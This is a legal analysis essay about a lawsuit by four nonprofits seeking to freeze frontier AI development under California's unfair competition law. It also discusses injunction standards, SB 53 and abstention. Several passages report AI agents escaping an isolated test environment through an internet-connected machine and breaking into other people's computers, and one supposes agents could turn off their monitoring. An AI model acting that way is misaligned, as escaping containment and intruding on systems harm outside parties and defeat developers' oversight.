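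There is good evidence that people inside the industry see it this way. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In September, Anthropic's Amodei called for an industrywide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

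This argument should work best under the balancing test, because it explains why the companies' own decisions aren't a reliable guide to whether a model is worth the risk. If a company would build a model for fear of a competitor even when it expects disaster, a judge can't assume, as one normally might, that the prospect of disaster would stop it.

Pressure from competitors is also a poor defense. In *Cel-Tech*, the justices noted that the two phone companies could no more make unfair sales together than either could separately. But they were referring to sales that were already unfair for another reason. Racing against competitors doesn't make safe conduct unfair, so the nonprofits must first prove that frontier AI development is dangerous. Other language in the decision favors the defendants, including a warning that courts must not prevent "rigorous, but fair, competitive strategies."

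Bot Mutiny also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, after Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to restrict the company. If the report is accurate, a developer can slow down on its own. OpenAI could cite the pause as evidence that it acts responsibly without a court order, while the nonprofits could argue it shows that continuing was a choice.

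Agreeing to slow down together has its own legal risk. Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have brought a proposed class action in federal court, claiming that the September exchange between the company heads was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to stop the companies from agreeing to slow down, but Huamani reports that they don't object to any company slowing down on its own. The nonprofits want an injunction to stop the companies from racing, which would avoid the antitrust problem because obeying a judge isn't a deal between competitors. The subscribers still wouldn't think they were better off with weaker models, and their view of what consumers want is evidence for the companies under both the balancing test and the federal test.

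### How the fraudulent prong normally works

A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public. Press accounts of the nonprofits' case don't mention a claim of fraudulent practices, and Hetzscholdt, who summarizes the whole 63-page complaint, describes only claims of unlawful and unfair practices.

A dispute over Anthropic's subscriptions illustrates a typical deception case. Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith accused the company of misleading customers by advertising its Claude Max plans as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. Pro costs up to $20 a month, and the two Max plans cost $100 and $200. The multiples were accurate for each five-hour session, but Anthropic also imposed weekly limits that didn't rise in proportion. By the plaintiffs' calculation for one model, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times as much use per week as Pro, and the $200 plan gave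 six times as much.

Anthropic argued that the terms clearly referred to use per session and wouldn't have misled a reasonable consumer, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). It had also added an asterisk and a note about limits to its sales page. Judge Alex Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), dated November 6. He let the case continue but dismissed some claims with permission to amend them. He reasoned that because people pay for Claude by the month, they could easily take "5x" to mean five times as much in a month.

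Tse was applying the reasonable-consumer test to a claim under a related statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, but courts use the same test for fraudulent practices under the UCL. A plaintiff has to show that a significant portion of the public, or of the company's targeted customers, could be misled while acting reasonably. Judges rarely dismiss such claims at the start, because whether an advertisement misleads people is usually a question of fact.

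Unlike the plaintiffs in *Kahn*, the AI nonprofits cannot point to an exact phrase, a measurable difference between the promise and the product, or a price they paid.

### Who has to believe the lie

A private plaintiff must also have relied on the deception. The leading case is *In re Tobacco II* (2009), in which California smokers accused cigarette companies of lying for decades about the dangers of smoking. After Proposition 64, a trial judge decertified their class action, reasoning that every smoker in the class now had to prove reliance and loss. The California Supreme Court held that only the named plaintiffs had to prove these, and that they didn't have to show the lies were the only or main reason they smoked. If they had seen a long advertising campaign, they didn't need to identify the particular advertisements that misled them.

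These rules are generous, but they don't help the plaintiffs much here. The tobacco companies publicly denied a danger they were accused of knowing about, while AI executives have publicized the danger of their own products. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs even write that the defendants "have been frank about where this leaves us as a society", and that they "are not wrong" about the risks. It is very hard for the plaintiffs to claim that these statements deceived the public when they say the statements are true.

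Reliance would be just as difficult for the nonprofits to prove. They say they moved staff to AI work because they took the danger seriously, which means they believed the warnings. Nothing in press accounts suggests that any of the four lost money by trusting a promise that AI was safe.

The plaintiffs could instead argue that the executives exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. The exaggeration might be deceptive if it led investors or customers to pay more. But this argument would contradict the rest of the case, which depends on the warnings being right.

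### What a claim over safety promises would need

A better deception claim would be about a company's safety reassurances. A company that warns of AI's dangers can still mislead people about what it is doing to control them. The plaintiff would need to identify a specific statement, such as a claim that the company tests its models in an environment they can't escape, and have evidence that the statement was false or misleading when made. Vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" usually don't count, because courts regard them as ordinary sales talk.

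The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on September 29, could be a source of such statements. EconoTimes reports that it calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks as they train and deploy models. If a developer advertised to customers that it had signed the accord but never intended to commission any checks, the advertising could well deceive people. A developer that was only slow to commission them would be harder to sue, because the accord sets no mandatory timeline.

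A company can also deceive by omission. If a company publicly described its monitoring as reliable while its engineers knew that agents could turn it off, a court might find the description misleading for omitting this. The nonprofits would probably need internal records from discovery to prove what the engineers knew.

They would also need a different plaintiff, such as a business that paid for an AI service because of a safety promise and would have paid less, or nothing, if it had known the truth. Public officials can sue over deceptive practices without showing that they relied on them or lost money, and California's attorney general has already accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

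Even if the nonprofits proved deception, they wouldn't get the freeze they want. The natural remedy for a false safety promise is an order to correct the statement or keep the promise, and the company could do either while training a more capable model.

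## Could a judge order the freeze the plaintiffs want?

A judge who found that building more capable AI was itself unlawful or unfair could order the companies to stop. But if the nonprofits prove only that some companies let their agents break into other people's computers, they will more likely get an order about testing and security. The wording of the proposed limit is also a problem, because on one reading OpenAI exceeded it within days of the filing.

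### What section 17203 allows

The phrase "proposes to engage" in section 17203 of the California Business and Professions Code fits the statute's purpose. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court repeated that the legislature mainly wanted a streamlined way to prevent "ongoing or threatened acts" of unfair competition. The AI companies can hardly deny that they propose to build more capable models, but they will dispute that doing so is unfair competition.

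The judge may make any orders that "may be necessary to prevent" the practice, and can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of property or a business on the court's behalf. The companies will rely heavily on the word "necessary". To halt development after finding only careless testing, the judge would have to explain why no lesser order would prevent the careless testing.

Private plaintiffs can't get damages under the UCL, and they can get a defendant's profits only if they had a right to that money. In *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003), the plaintiff represented a Canadian bidder for a South Korean military radar contract and stood to earn a commission of more than $30 million. The contract went to an American firm whose bid was about $50 million higher. Korea Supply alleged that the American firm's agent had bribed two officers and offered the defense minister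 bribes and sexual favors, and it asked for the firm's profits. The California Supreme Court refused, even assuming the allegations were true, because the profits had never belonged to Korea Supply.

The justices added that the legislature did not give courts "unlimited equitable powers" under section 17203. The AI companies will surely quote this, but the dispute was about money, and the justices accepted in the same opinion that judges may use their powers to prevent unfair practices. The nonprofits are asking the court only to prevent such practices. In *Clayworth v. Pfizer* (2010), in which pharmacies accused drug makers of fixing prices, the court held that a plaintiff can seek an injunction under the UCL even if it has no right to restitution.

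### An order before trial

As of November 18, Australasian Lawyer had not mentioned a motion for a preliminary injunction. If the nonprofits wait long to file one, the companies will argue that the delay is inconsistent with fearing a catastrophe.

A California judge deciding such a motion weighs two factors, according to Schorr Law's *Standards for Obtaining a Preliminary Injunction in California*. The first is how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial. The second is how the harm the plaintiff would suffer in the meantime without the injunction compares with the harm the defendant would suffer under it. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other. The goal is "to minimize the harm which an erroneous interim decision may cause," according to a 1983 California Supreme Court decision quoted in the Calaveras Superior Court's *Civil tentative ruling* (2021).

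A federal appeals judge, Richard Posner, turned a similar idea into a formula in 1986. If p is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, the judge should grant the injunction when

p × (harm from wrongly refusing it) > (1 − p) × (harm from wrongly granting it).

California judges don't do this calculation, but it shows why the nonprofits might do better than expected. Suppose a judge gives them a 5 percent chance of winning. The calculation would then favor a freeze only if wrongly refusing it would do more than 19 times as much harm as wrongly granting it, and human extinction is far more than 19 times worse than lost revenue. But the judge would have to multiply the harm of extinction by the probability that it happens before the trial ends and by the probability that this order would prevent it, and nobody has good figures for either.

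The plaintiff must also have at least some possibility of winning the case, however the harms compare. In *Common Cause v. Board of Supervisors* (1989), the California Supreme Court threw out a preliminary injunction that would have made Los Angeles County use its employees to register voters, because the plaintiffs could not win on the law. So if the judge decides that no law forbids training a more capable model, the motion fails no matter how large the danger is.

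The nonprofits also have to show harm before trial, and the staff time that gives them standing won't weigh much against a halt to five companies' main research. The California Supreme Court considered a similar imbalance in *White v. Davis* (2003), where taxpayers had persuaded a trial judge to stop the state from making many payments while the budget was late. The court held that the order was an abuse of discretion, because the taxpayers' general interest in lawful spending let them sue but didn't outweigh the harm to everyone waiting for the money. The nonprofits would therefore have to rely on harm to the public and prove that the threat exists before trial.

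Denying an injunction can also be an abuse of discretion. In *Robbins v. Superior Court*, a 1985 case about Sacramento County's treatment of poor people who needed aid, the California Supreme Court held that it is one if the denial would greatly harm the plaintiffs and the injunction would do the defendants little harm. A freeze would plainly do the AI companies more than a little harm, so the second condition isn't met here.

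Even so, California judges have issued very disruptive orders before trial. In August 2020, in a case that rested partly on the UCL, a San Francisco Superior Court judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. The companies warned that they might have to shut down in the state, but an appeals court upheld the order that October, reasoning that a company suffers no serious harm from having to obey the law. In *People v. Black Hawk Tobacco*, a seller of untaxed cigarettes also lost after arguing that an injunction would close its business and put 30 people out of work.

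Public officials brought both cases, and they had an advantage that private groups lack. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 zoning case, if the government will probably win and the law it is enforcing specifically provides for injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The case against Uber and Lyft also relied on a detailed statute on who counts as an employee, and California has no comparable statute on how capable an AI model may be.

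### The bond and the appeal

A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California must post a bond to compensate the defendant if the court later decides the injunction was wrong. The exemption for public agencies doesn't cover the nonprofits. In a software dispute that reached the California Court of Appeal (2016), the trial judge set the bond at what the customer still owed the developer, an $80,000 final payment minus penalties for late delivery.

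The sums would be much larger here. Two days after the suit, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic planned to raise as much as $64.35 billion by selling shares to the public, and buyers would presumably be paying for future models. If a judge thought a year without new models could cost a company like Anthropic several billion dollars, the bond could exceed anything the four nonprofits could afford. This may be one reason they haven't asked for a preliminary injunction.

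Either side could appeal the decision immediately. The appeals court would give the trial judge considerable latitude on the balance of harms, because the decision rests in the trial court's "sound discretion" (California Court of Appeal, 1987). The appeals court would decide purely legal questions for itself, including whether the UCL covers AI development.

Whether the freeze applied during the appeal would depend on what the order required. In California, an order that only forbids something normally stays in force while the defendant appeals, but an appeal automatically suspends an order that makes the defendant change the status quo. An order not to start training a new model would probably stay in force, while an order to withdraw a model that customers were already using would probably be suspended.

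### An order after trial

To get a permanent injunction, the nonprofits would have to prove their case at trial and show that the wrong is likely to continue or happen again. Their evidence of likely repetition is strong against OpenAI, given its many reported losses of control in testing, and weaker against the companies whose systems don't appear in the list of incidents.

The date in the request might make little sense by the time of a final judgment, though. The nonprofits want to limit each company to what it had on November 12, 2026. If the trial ended three years later, the companies would have been selling better models for most of that time, and the judge would have to either order them to withdraw those models or move the date forward. Moving the date would be more practical, but it would let the companies keep three years of the progress that the nonprofits consider dangerous.

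### What counts as "more capable"?

ABC News reports that the plaintiffs want to stop the companies from developing or deploying "new AI models". EconoTimes more precisely describes a ban on systems more capable than each company's "most capable systems at the time of filing". Under that ban, a company could still release a new model that was cheaper, faster or easier to use, as long as it wasn't more capable.

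The order would need to define "developing", "deploying" and "system". "Developing" might begin with the first experiment, with the main training run, or when the model passes the old limit, which nobody can know for certain until they test the model. "Deploying" might include use inside the company. A "system" could be a single model, or a model with its tools and the other agents working with it. If it is only the model, a company could obey the order and still accomplish much more by running thousands of agents at once, and the July incident involved hundreds of agents.

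The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models, shows how much the baseline matters. On November 11, 2026, the day before the suit, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied Fable, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on November 17.

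No order was in place when OpenAI released it. But suppose a judge had granted the request on the day of filing and used this index to measure capability.

| How the judge sets the limit | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's limit | Could OpenAI release GPT-6.2 Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's best public system | 174 | 169 | No |
| Each company's best system, released or not | At least 174 | At least 169 | Yes, if OpenAI had finished it by November 12 |
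| One limit for everyone, set by the best public system | 174 | 174 | Probably, though a near tie could lead to a dispute |

The reported wording fits the second row best, since it refers to the companies' systems without saying they must be public. OpenAI had very likely finished GPT-6.2 Astra by November 12, because companies usually test a model before releasing it. It may also have had something stronger, just as it was testing an unreleased model in July. The limit would therefore depend on facts that only the companies know, and each company would have a reason to make its secret systems sound as capable as possible.

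Limiting each company based on its own public systems would be easier to check, but it would preserve the companies' current ranking for as long as the order lasted, which would be an odd use of a law against unfair competition. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Anthropic's five-point lead equals about four months of progress. A company further behind could not build a model as good as one that anyone can already buy from Anthropic.

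The nonprofits can answer that each extra company with a dangerous model creates another chance for something to go wrong, and that a court deals with each defendant's own conduct. A common limit would also let the trailing companies race to reach it. But it would treat the companies alike, and a model's danger doesn't depend on which company was ahead in November.

The index has problems of its own as a legal limit. It reduces capability to one number, so a model could become much better at hacking while getting slightly worse at other things and stay under the limit. An improvement in reliability could push a model over the limit even if it made the model safer. A freeze would also reverse companies' usual incentive to make their models score well on tests.

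A judge could instead limit the computation used in training, which is easier to count. California's SB 53 already uses a similar threshold, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Computation is also only a rough measure, since researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of it.

### When does AI do research autonomously?

The second order would stop AI systems from "autonomously" conducting or directing research toward more capable systems. It would add fairly little if the companies obeyed a complete ban on developing such systems. It is most useful to the nonprofits as a fallback if the judge rejects the cap on capability, because it would let the companies keep developing more capable systems as long as people remained in charge of the research.

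An engineer who asks a model to write code, reads it and decides whether to use it is clearly doing the research with a tool. That clearly isn't true of a company that tells thousands of agents to invent a better training method and comes back a month later. Much of the work in between is hard to classify. For example, an AI system might propose 200 experiments, run them overnight and recommend the best result, after which a researcher clicks "approve". The researcher made the final decision but may have understood very little of what led to it.

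EconoTimes describes the order as covering AI that conducts "or" directs the work, so human direction alone might not be enough if the agents carry out the experiments by themselves. Read strictly, the order could stop much of AI companies' daily work, but a loose reading could let a company comply by having somebody sign a form. To make the order workable, the judge would have to specify which decisions require a person, such as starting a large training run, and what that person must review first.

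It's also unclear whether the companies would have to police their customers. For example, a university laboratory could use Claude to run AI experiments. The university isn't a defendant, and Anthropic's only involvement would be providing the system.

A waiting period would avoid some of these difficulties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. It is easier for a judge to check whether a company waited two weeks than whether its research was autonomous, but two weeks may not be long enough to find a model's flaws.

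### Would a narrower order do?

Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this injunction much weaker, especially if the nonprofits can prove only the intrusions. An order to prevent further intrusions could require a company to test hacking abilities only on networks with no outside connection, stop a test when its monitoring fails, and promptly tell anyone whose computers its agents enter. The order wouldn't have to mention how capable the model is.

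In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked a federal judge in California to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train Claude. The judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the judge found the request too broad and poorly defined. It would have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including ones the publishers had yet to acquire, and Anthropic had no clear way to identify them. The publishers also hadn't shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't compensate for later. They had no evidence of lost deals, and their claims about a future market for training data were speculative.

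The AI companies can use nearly all of this. A list of songs can at least be written down, but there is no agreed way to rank AI systems. The nonprofits' request also goes beyond their evidence in the same way the publishers' did. The publishers' evidence of damage to their reputations came mainly from what Claude wrote, but they wanted to restrict how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic had already agreed to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics, so the judge considered that part of the problem dealt with. In the nonprofits' case, the proven harm comes mainly from what agents did, but they want to restrict development.

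The comparison is limited because *Concord* was a copyright case under the federal test for injunctions, which gives irreparable harm a more rigid role than California's test does. The publishers were also worried about losing licensing fees, which a court can usually compensate, whereas no court could compensate anyone for the extinction these plaintiffs fear.

The nonprofits' best reply is that capability is the cause of the problem. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs call the systems "black boxes" and allege that no reliable method exists to control them, and that the danger therefore grows with every increase in capability. If they prove this, ordering a company to test more carefully would not solve the problem, because the company could not reliably control the systems it was testing. They can point out that OpenAI already had an isolated environment in July and that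 the agents got out of it.

This is a serious argument, but one failure of a test environment doesn't prove it. The agents escaped through a machine with internet access, and that route wouldn't have existed on a network with no such machine. The nonprofits would need evidence that good containment also fails, or that the danger appears after release, when a model has to be online to be useful.

The plaintiffs have some support in *Acuna*, the San Jose gang case, which lets a judge ban conduct that is harmless in itself, such as standing together, if it contributes to a nuisance. However, the order in that case covered only four blocks.

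*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general wants a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny. A conditional order like this doesn't require the judge to measure capability, and it lets the company keep building models if it meets the condition. The nonprofits might accept a similar order from the San Francisco judge, who isn't limited to the exact wording of their request. If the nonprofits are right that nobody can control these systems, no company would meet the condition, and the order would amount to a freeze.

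The parties could also agree on terms, as the publishers and Anthropic did for Claude's answers. Agreements about each company's own testing would carry fairly little antitrust risk, but a joint agreement by all five companies to cap capability would be riskier, given the subscribers' antitrust suit.

### Checking compliance, inside California and outside it

Someone would have to check whether the companies were obeying the freeze. Large training runs use enormous numbers of chips for weeks, so an inspector with access to a company's computing records could probably detect one. Small experiments that lead to better methods are much harder to detect. The judge could appoint a technical expert to inspect records and test models, and could require the companies to report regularly. Appointing a receiver to take control of a company would be an extreme step when the company is solvent and can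 follow orders itself.

The penalties for violating an injunction are small for companies of this size. Under section 17207 of the same code, anyone who intentionally violates a UCL injunction can owe up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A year of daily violations could cost about $2.2 million, and only public officials can sue for the money. A judge can also punish contempt with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to five days in jail. Jail would worry executives more than the fines. A company that is selling shares to the public also has strong reasons not to defy a court openly.

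The UCL doesn't normally apply to conduct outside California. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply it to overtime that Oracle owed to nonresident employees for work in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, so the nonprofits can argue that the important decisions happen there even if the chips are elsewhere. SpaceX has a better argument that the UCL doesn't cover its training runs, because it is based in Texas and its Colossus 2 data center is in Tennessee.

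Once a court has power over a company and finds that the law covers its conduct, it can bar the company from that conduct anywhere. Otherwise a company could escape the order by moving a training run to Nevada. An injunction also binds people who knowingly help a defendant evade it. The nonprofits sued Google LLC and not its parent, Alphabet, so there could be a dispute over whether an injunction covers work that another Alphabet company did independently.

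### What would a freeze achieve while others continue?

The order would bind only the defendants, so Amazon, Chinese developers and everyone else could continue development. If a developer outside the case were 10 points behind the leaders on the Epoch index and improved at the recent rate of 14 points a year, it would catch up in about nine months. After that, the most capable systems would belong to companies that the San Francisco judge doesn't control, and some of them might be less careful than Anthropic or OpenAI.

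The nonprofits have good answers to part of this. Those nine months could be valuable if researchers used them to improve safety. Developers behind the leaders learn from them, so they would probably slow down once the leaders stopped. And a factory isn't allowed to keep polluting a river just because another factory upstream pollutes it too. But a judge may weigh an injunction's benefits against its harms, which again favors a short freeze over a permanent one.

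California courts may modify or end an injunction when the facts change, so a company that found a reliable way to control its systems could ask to resume development. The nonprofits can argue that this makes a freeze less drastic than it sounds. The companies will reply that they would have to prove to a judge that their research is safe before doing it, when some of the proof could come only from that research.

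### Does Anthropic's delay make an order unnecessary?

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

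A defendant can sometimes avoid an injunction by stopping the disputed practice in good faith if the practice is unlikely to resume. Anthropic's delay doesn't qualify, because the company has said it intends to begin training in January at the earliest. The nonprofits could even quote the announcement to show that Anthropic "proposes to engage" in the conduct they want to stop.

The delay weakens any request for an emergency order against Anthropic in December. It also makes the company look willing to take precautions without a court order, which could matter to a judge choosing between a freeze and a narrower order. But Anthropic would find it harder to claim that even a brief pause would do it irreparable harm. It could still make that claim about a pause of several years. Anthropic's choice doesn't affect the plans of Google, Meta or SpaceX.

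In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is about right, the nonprofits can fairly argue that voluntary delays by one company are no substitute for an order against all five. But the companies can use the same estimate to argue that stopping some developers achieves little while others continue.

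## Would a California court leave the question to lawmakers?

A California court would probably leave the freeze to lawmakers, but it would have much less reason to do the same with the hacking incidents. The companies have two defenses. The safe harbor rule bars UCL claims over conduct that the legislature has permitted or shielded from suit. Judicial abstention lets a judge withhold relief that the UCL would otherwise allow, because the legislature or a regulator is better placed to deal with the matter. The safe harbor defense looks weak, since no California law permits companies to build ever more capable AI. Abstention is a bigger threat to the nonprofits because it doesn't require such permission.

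### Silence isn't permission

The safe harbor rule comes from *Cel-Tech*, the 1999 mobile phone case. The California Supreme Court held that if lawmakers have permitted conduct, or have "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie", judges can't overrule them by calling the conduct unfair. The court relied on *Rubin v. Green* (1993), in which the owner of a mobile home park sued lawyers over how they had recruited residents for a suit against the park. A state statute protects communications connected with litigation from most civil claims, and the owner couldn't avoid that statute by relabeling the claim as unfair competition.

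But a law doesn't create a safe harbor merely by failing to forbid something. The justices pointed out that the robbery statute doesn't make murder lawful just because it doesn't prohibit murder. Another law stops a UCL claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct.

The court applied this distinction in *De La Torre v. CashCall, Inc.* (2018). CashCall made $2,600 loans to people with poor credit, repayable over 42 months at an annual rate of 96 percent and later 135 percent. At the higher rate, a borrower making equal monthly payments would repay about $12,400. California capped interest only on consumer loans below $2,500, and CashCall argued that this exemption was a safe harbor for larger loans. The justices disagreed because the same 1985 bill that lifted the cap on larger loans also outlawed unconscionable ones, meaning loans on terms so harsh and one-sided that they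 shock the conscience.

The justices also avoided deciding whether the safe harbor rule applies to the unlawful prong, so the AI nonprofits can argue that the rule affects only their unfairness claim.

In a brief to the Ninth Circuit in the dispute between Epic Games and Apple, the State of California (2022) argued that in antitrust cases the safe harbor covers "at most" conduct expressly exempt from liability. The California Court of Appeal's 2024 decision on Apple's treatment of Epic is a better precedent for the companies. The court found a safe harbor even though no statute expressly permitted what Apple did. It relied on an old antitrust doctrine that lets a company decide on its own whom to do business with, and thought it significant that the legislature had left this doctrine alone for at least 45 years. But the court called its decision narrow and declined to hold that legislative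 inaction creates safe harbors in other fields. Lawmakers have also had only a few years to consider frontier AI, far less time than they had to revisit the antitrust doctrine.

### What SB 53 requires

The companies' best candidate for a safe harbor is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model above the act's computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

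As enacted, the law requires such a company to publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, reduces the risks it finds and protects its models from theft. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, which is relevant because the July agents escaped from an internal test. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report dangers.

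The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident also has to involve one of the following:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
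- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack may not have qualified on that ground, since press accounts mention no injuries.

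Only the state attorney general can sue for the act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The nonprofits could still try to use a violation as the basis for a UCL claim, as the California Supreme Court allowed in the cigarette case, because they want an injunction rather than a penalty. But a court would most naturally order a company that broke its own framework to follow it, and the company could do that while training a better model.

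### Did the legislature choose transparency over prohibition?

The companies can make a respectable argument that it did. The legislature considered frontier AI, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers the nonprofits' main fears, which are weapons, hacking and models escaping human control. It responded by requiring companies to disclose and report. In 2024 it had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut covered models down. Newsom vetoed it, and the legislature passed the milder law the next year. A judge who ordered the freeze would be imposing a stricter rule than SB 1047.

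The nonprofits can answer that a disclosure law doesn't license anything, just as requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades doesn't permit them to serve unsafe food. SB 53 doesn't grant developers immunity from lawsuits. A provision near its end makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws and preserves existing rights and remedies, which is very hard to reconcile with a safe harbor. The veto of SB 1047 gives the companies only limited support, because a majority of legislators had voted for the bill before the governor rejected it. In 2025, the year they passed SB 53, legislators also passed AB 316, which stops developers from blaming an AI system's autonomy when someone sues them, so legislators evidently expected courts to hear some cases about AI.

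The nonprofits have the stronger argument. *Cel-Tech*'s example of a real safe harbor is a packaging law that expressly exempted wholesalers and retailers from liability. The UCL has also applied to an industry regulated much more heavily than SB 53 regulates AI. In *Quelimane v. Stewart Title* (1998), the plaintiffs accused title insurers of conspiring to refuse to insure property bought at tax sales. The California Supreme Court held that the state's Insurance Code displaced the UCL only for activities related to setting rates. The Court of Appeal acknowledged in the Apple case that even where a safe harbor exists, a UCL claim may proceed if the conduct independently breaks another law. So SB 53 wouldn't protect a company from a UCL claim based on section 502, the hacking law.

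### When judges decline to step in

A judge can accept all of this and still refuse to act. The UCL's private remedies are equitable, so a court has discretion over whether to grant them.

In *Desert Healthcare Dist. v. PacifiCare FHP, Inc.* (2001), the insurer PacifiCare had paid a doctors' group a flat fee per patient to arrange all of the patient's care, including hospital care. The group went bankrupt owing a Palm Springs hospital millions of dollars, and the hospital sued PacifiCare under the UCL for passing on too much risk with too little oversight. The California Court of Appeal ruled against the hospital because state law specifically allowed flat-fee contracts. It said it would have abstained anyway, because a remedy would have required a judge to decide how much risk an insurer may transfer and how closely it must supervise. The court thought judges were "ill-equipped to meddle"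 in the economics of health care finance.

The AI companies will say that a judge isn't equipped to decide how capable a model may be. They can cite *Wolfe v. State Farm* (1996), in which an appeals court refused to make insurers sell homeowners' policies. The insurers had cut back on selling them after the 1994 Northridge earthquake because the law required them to offer earthquake coverage too. The court reasoned that a judge would have to assess each insurer's risks and finances. In the AI case, a judge would have to assess the risks of models that five developers haven't built yet.

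A court may abstain even when a statute sets a clear number. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), the plaintiff accused a chain of nursing homes of providing less than the legal minimum of 3.2 nursing hours per patient per day. The trial judge would have had to classify each home and its employees, count their hours under different formulas, and monitor compliance across the state. A state health department already had the expertise and the legal duty to enforce the rule. The judge abstained, and the Court of Appeal affirmed.

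Both suits ended on a demurrer. The appeal in *Alvarado* was also hard to win because the higher court asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion. If the San Francisco judge abstains, the nonprofits will face the same standard on appeal.

The AI nonprofits can cite *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco*, a 2012 case about the same nursing-hours rule, in which another panel of the Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge who had abstained. The panel thought it wasn't yet clear that the judge would have to take over the agency's work. That reasoning could help the nonprofits get past a demurrer. But the residents in *Shuts* had also asked for damages, and equitable abstention can't dispose of a claim for damages. The nonprofits want only an injunction, so a judge who abstains can end their whole case.

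The hacking incidents are a poor fit for abstention, because a judge doesn't need an economic theory to decide whether agents entered a computer without permission. In *Desert Healthcare*, the court noted that selling cigarettes to minors was not the sort of complex economic issue that normally calls for abstention, and the nonprofits can argue the same about breaking into a server.

### The smog case

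The closest precedent for the freeze is *Diamond v. General Motors Corp.* (1971). Roger Diamond, who represented himself, sued 293 companies and municipalities over air pollution on behalf of all 7,119,184 residents of Los Angeles County. He sought billions of dollars, an order to stop the defendants from putting pollutants into the county's air, and a ban on selling or registering polluting cars there. He also asked for an administrator who would have existing cars refitted at the carmakers' expense. The trial judge dismissed the case on demurrers, and the California Court of Appeal affirmed.

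Much of the opinion is about the problems of a class action. Whether smog had injured someone depended on that person's health, job and address, so the court would have faced seven million separate claims against hundreds of defendants who hadn't acted together.

The rest of the opinion is about the injunction. Read literally, the order Diamond wanted would have closed most of the county's industry, at least for a time. He replied that the judge should have realized that Diamond "might settle for less than all he was seeking". But if the court wasn't going to ban pollution, it would have to decide how much to allow. The judges said that nobody disputed the need for controls, and that the real issue was "what kind, how much, how soon."

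Congress and the California legislature had already created agencies to answer those questions. The agencies did research, held hearings and set limits, which they could enforce by revoking licenses or going to court. Diamond didn't claim that anyone had exceeded the limits, but he thought they were too weak. He argued that industry had corrupted the other branches with lobbying and campaign money, so only the courts could solve the problem. Presiding Justice Files called this "an extravagant compliment" to the trial court, and wrote that its judge had been wise to decline the task.

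The AI nonprofits are in a similar position in several ways, though there are also large differences. They want to protect everybody from a danger that comes from useful work by many companies, and the freeze they seek doesn't depend on any company having broken a specific limit. If the judge thinks a complete freeze goes too far, somebody will have to decide what kind of development may continue, how much and how soon.

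| | Los Angeles smog, 1971 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 293 named companies and municipalities | Seven entities from five developer groups |
| Form of the suit | Class action for seven million people | Four nonprofits suing for themselves |
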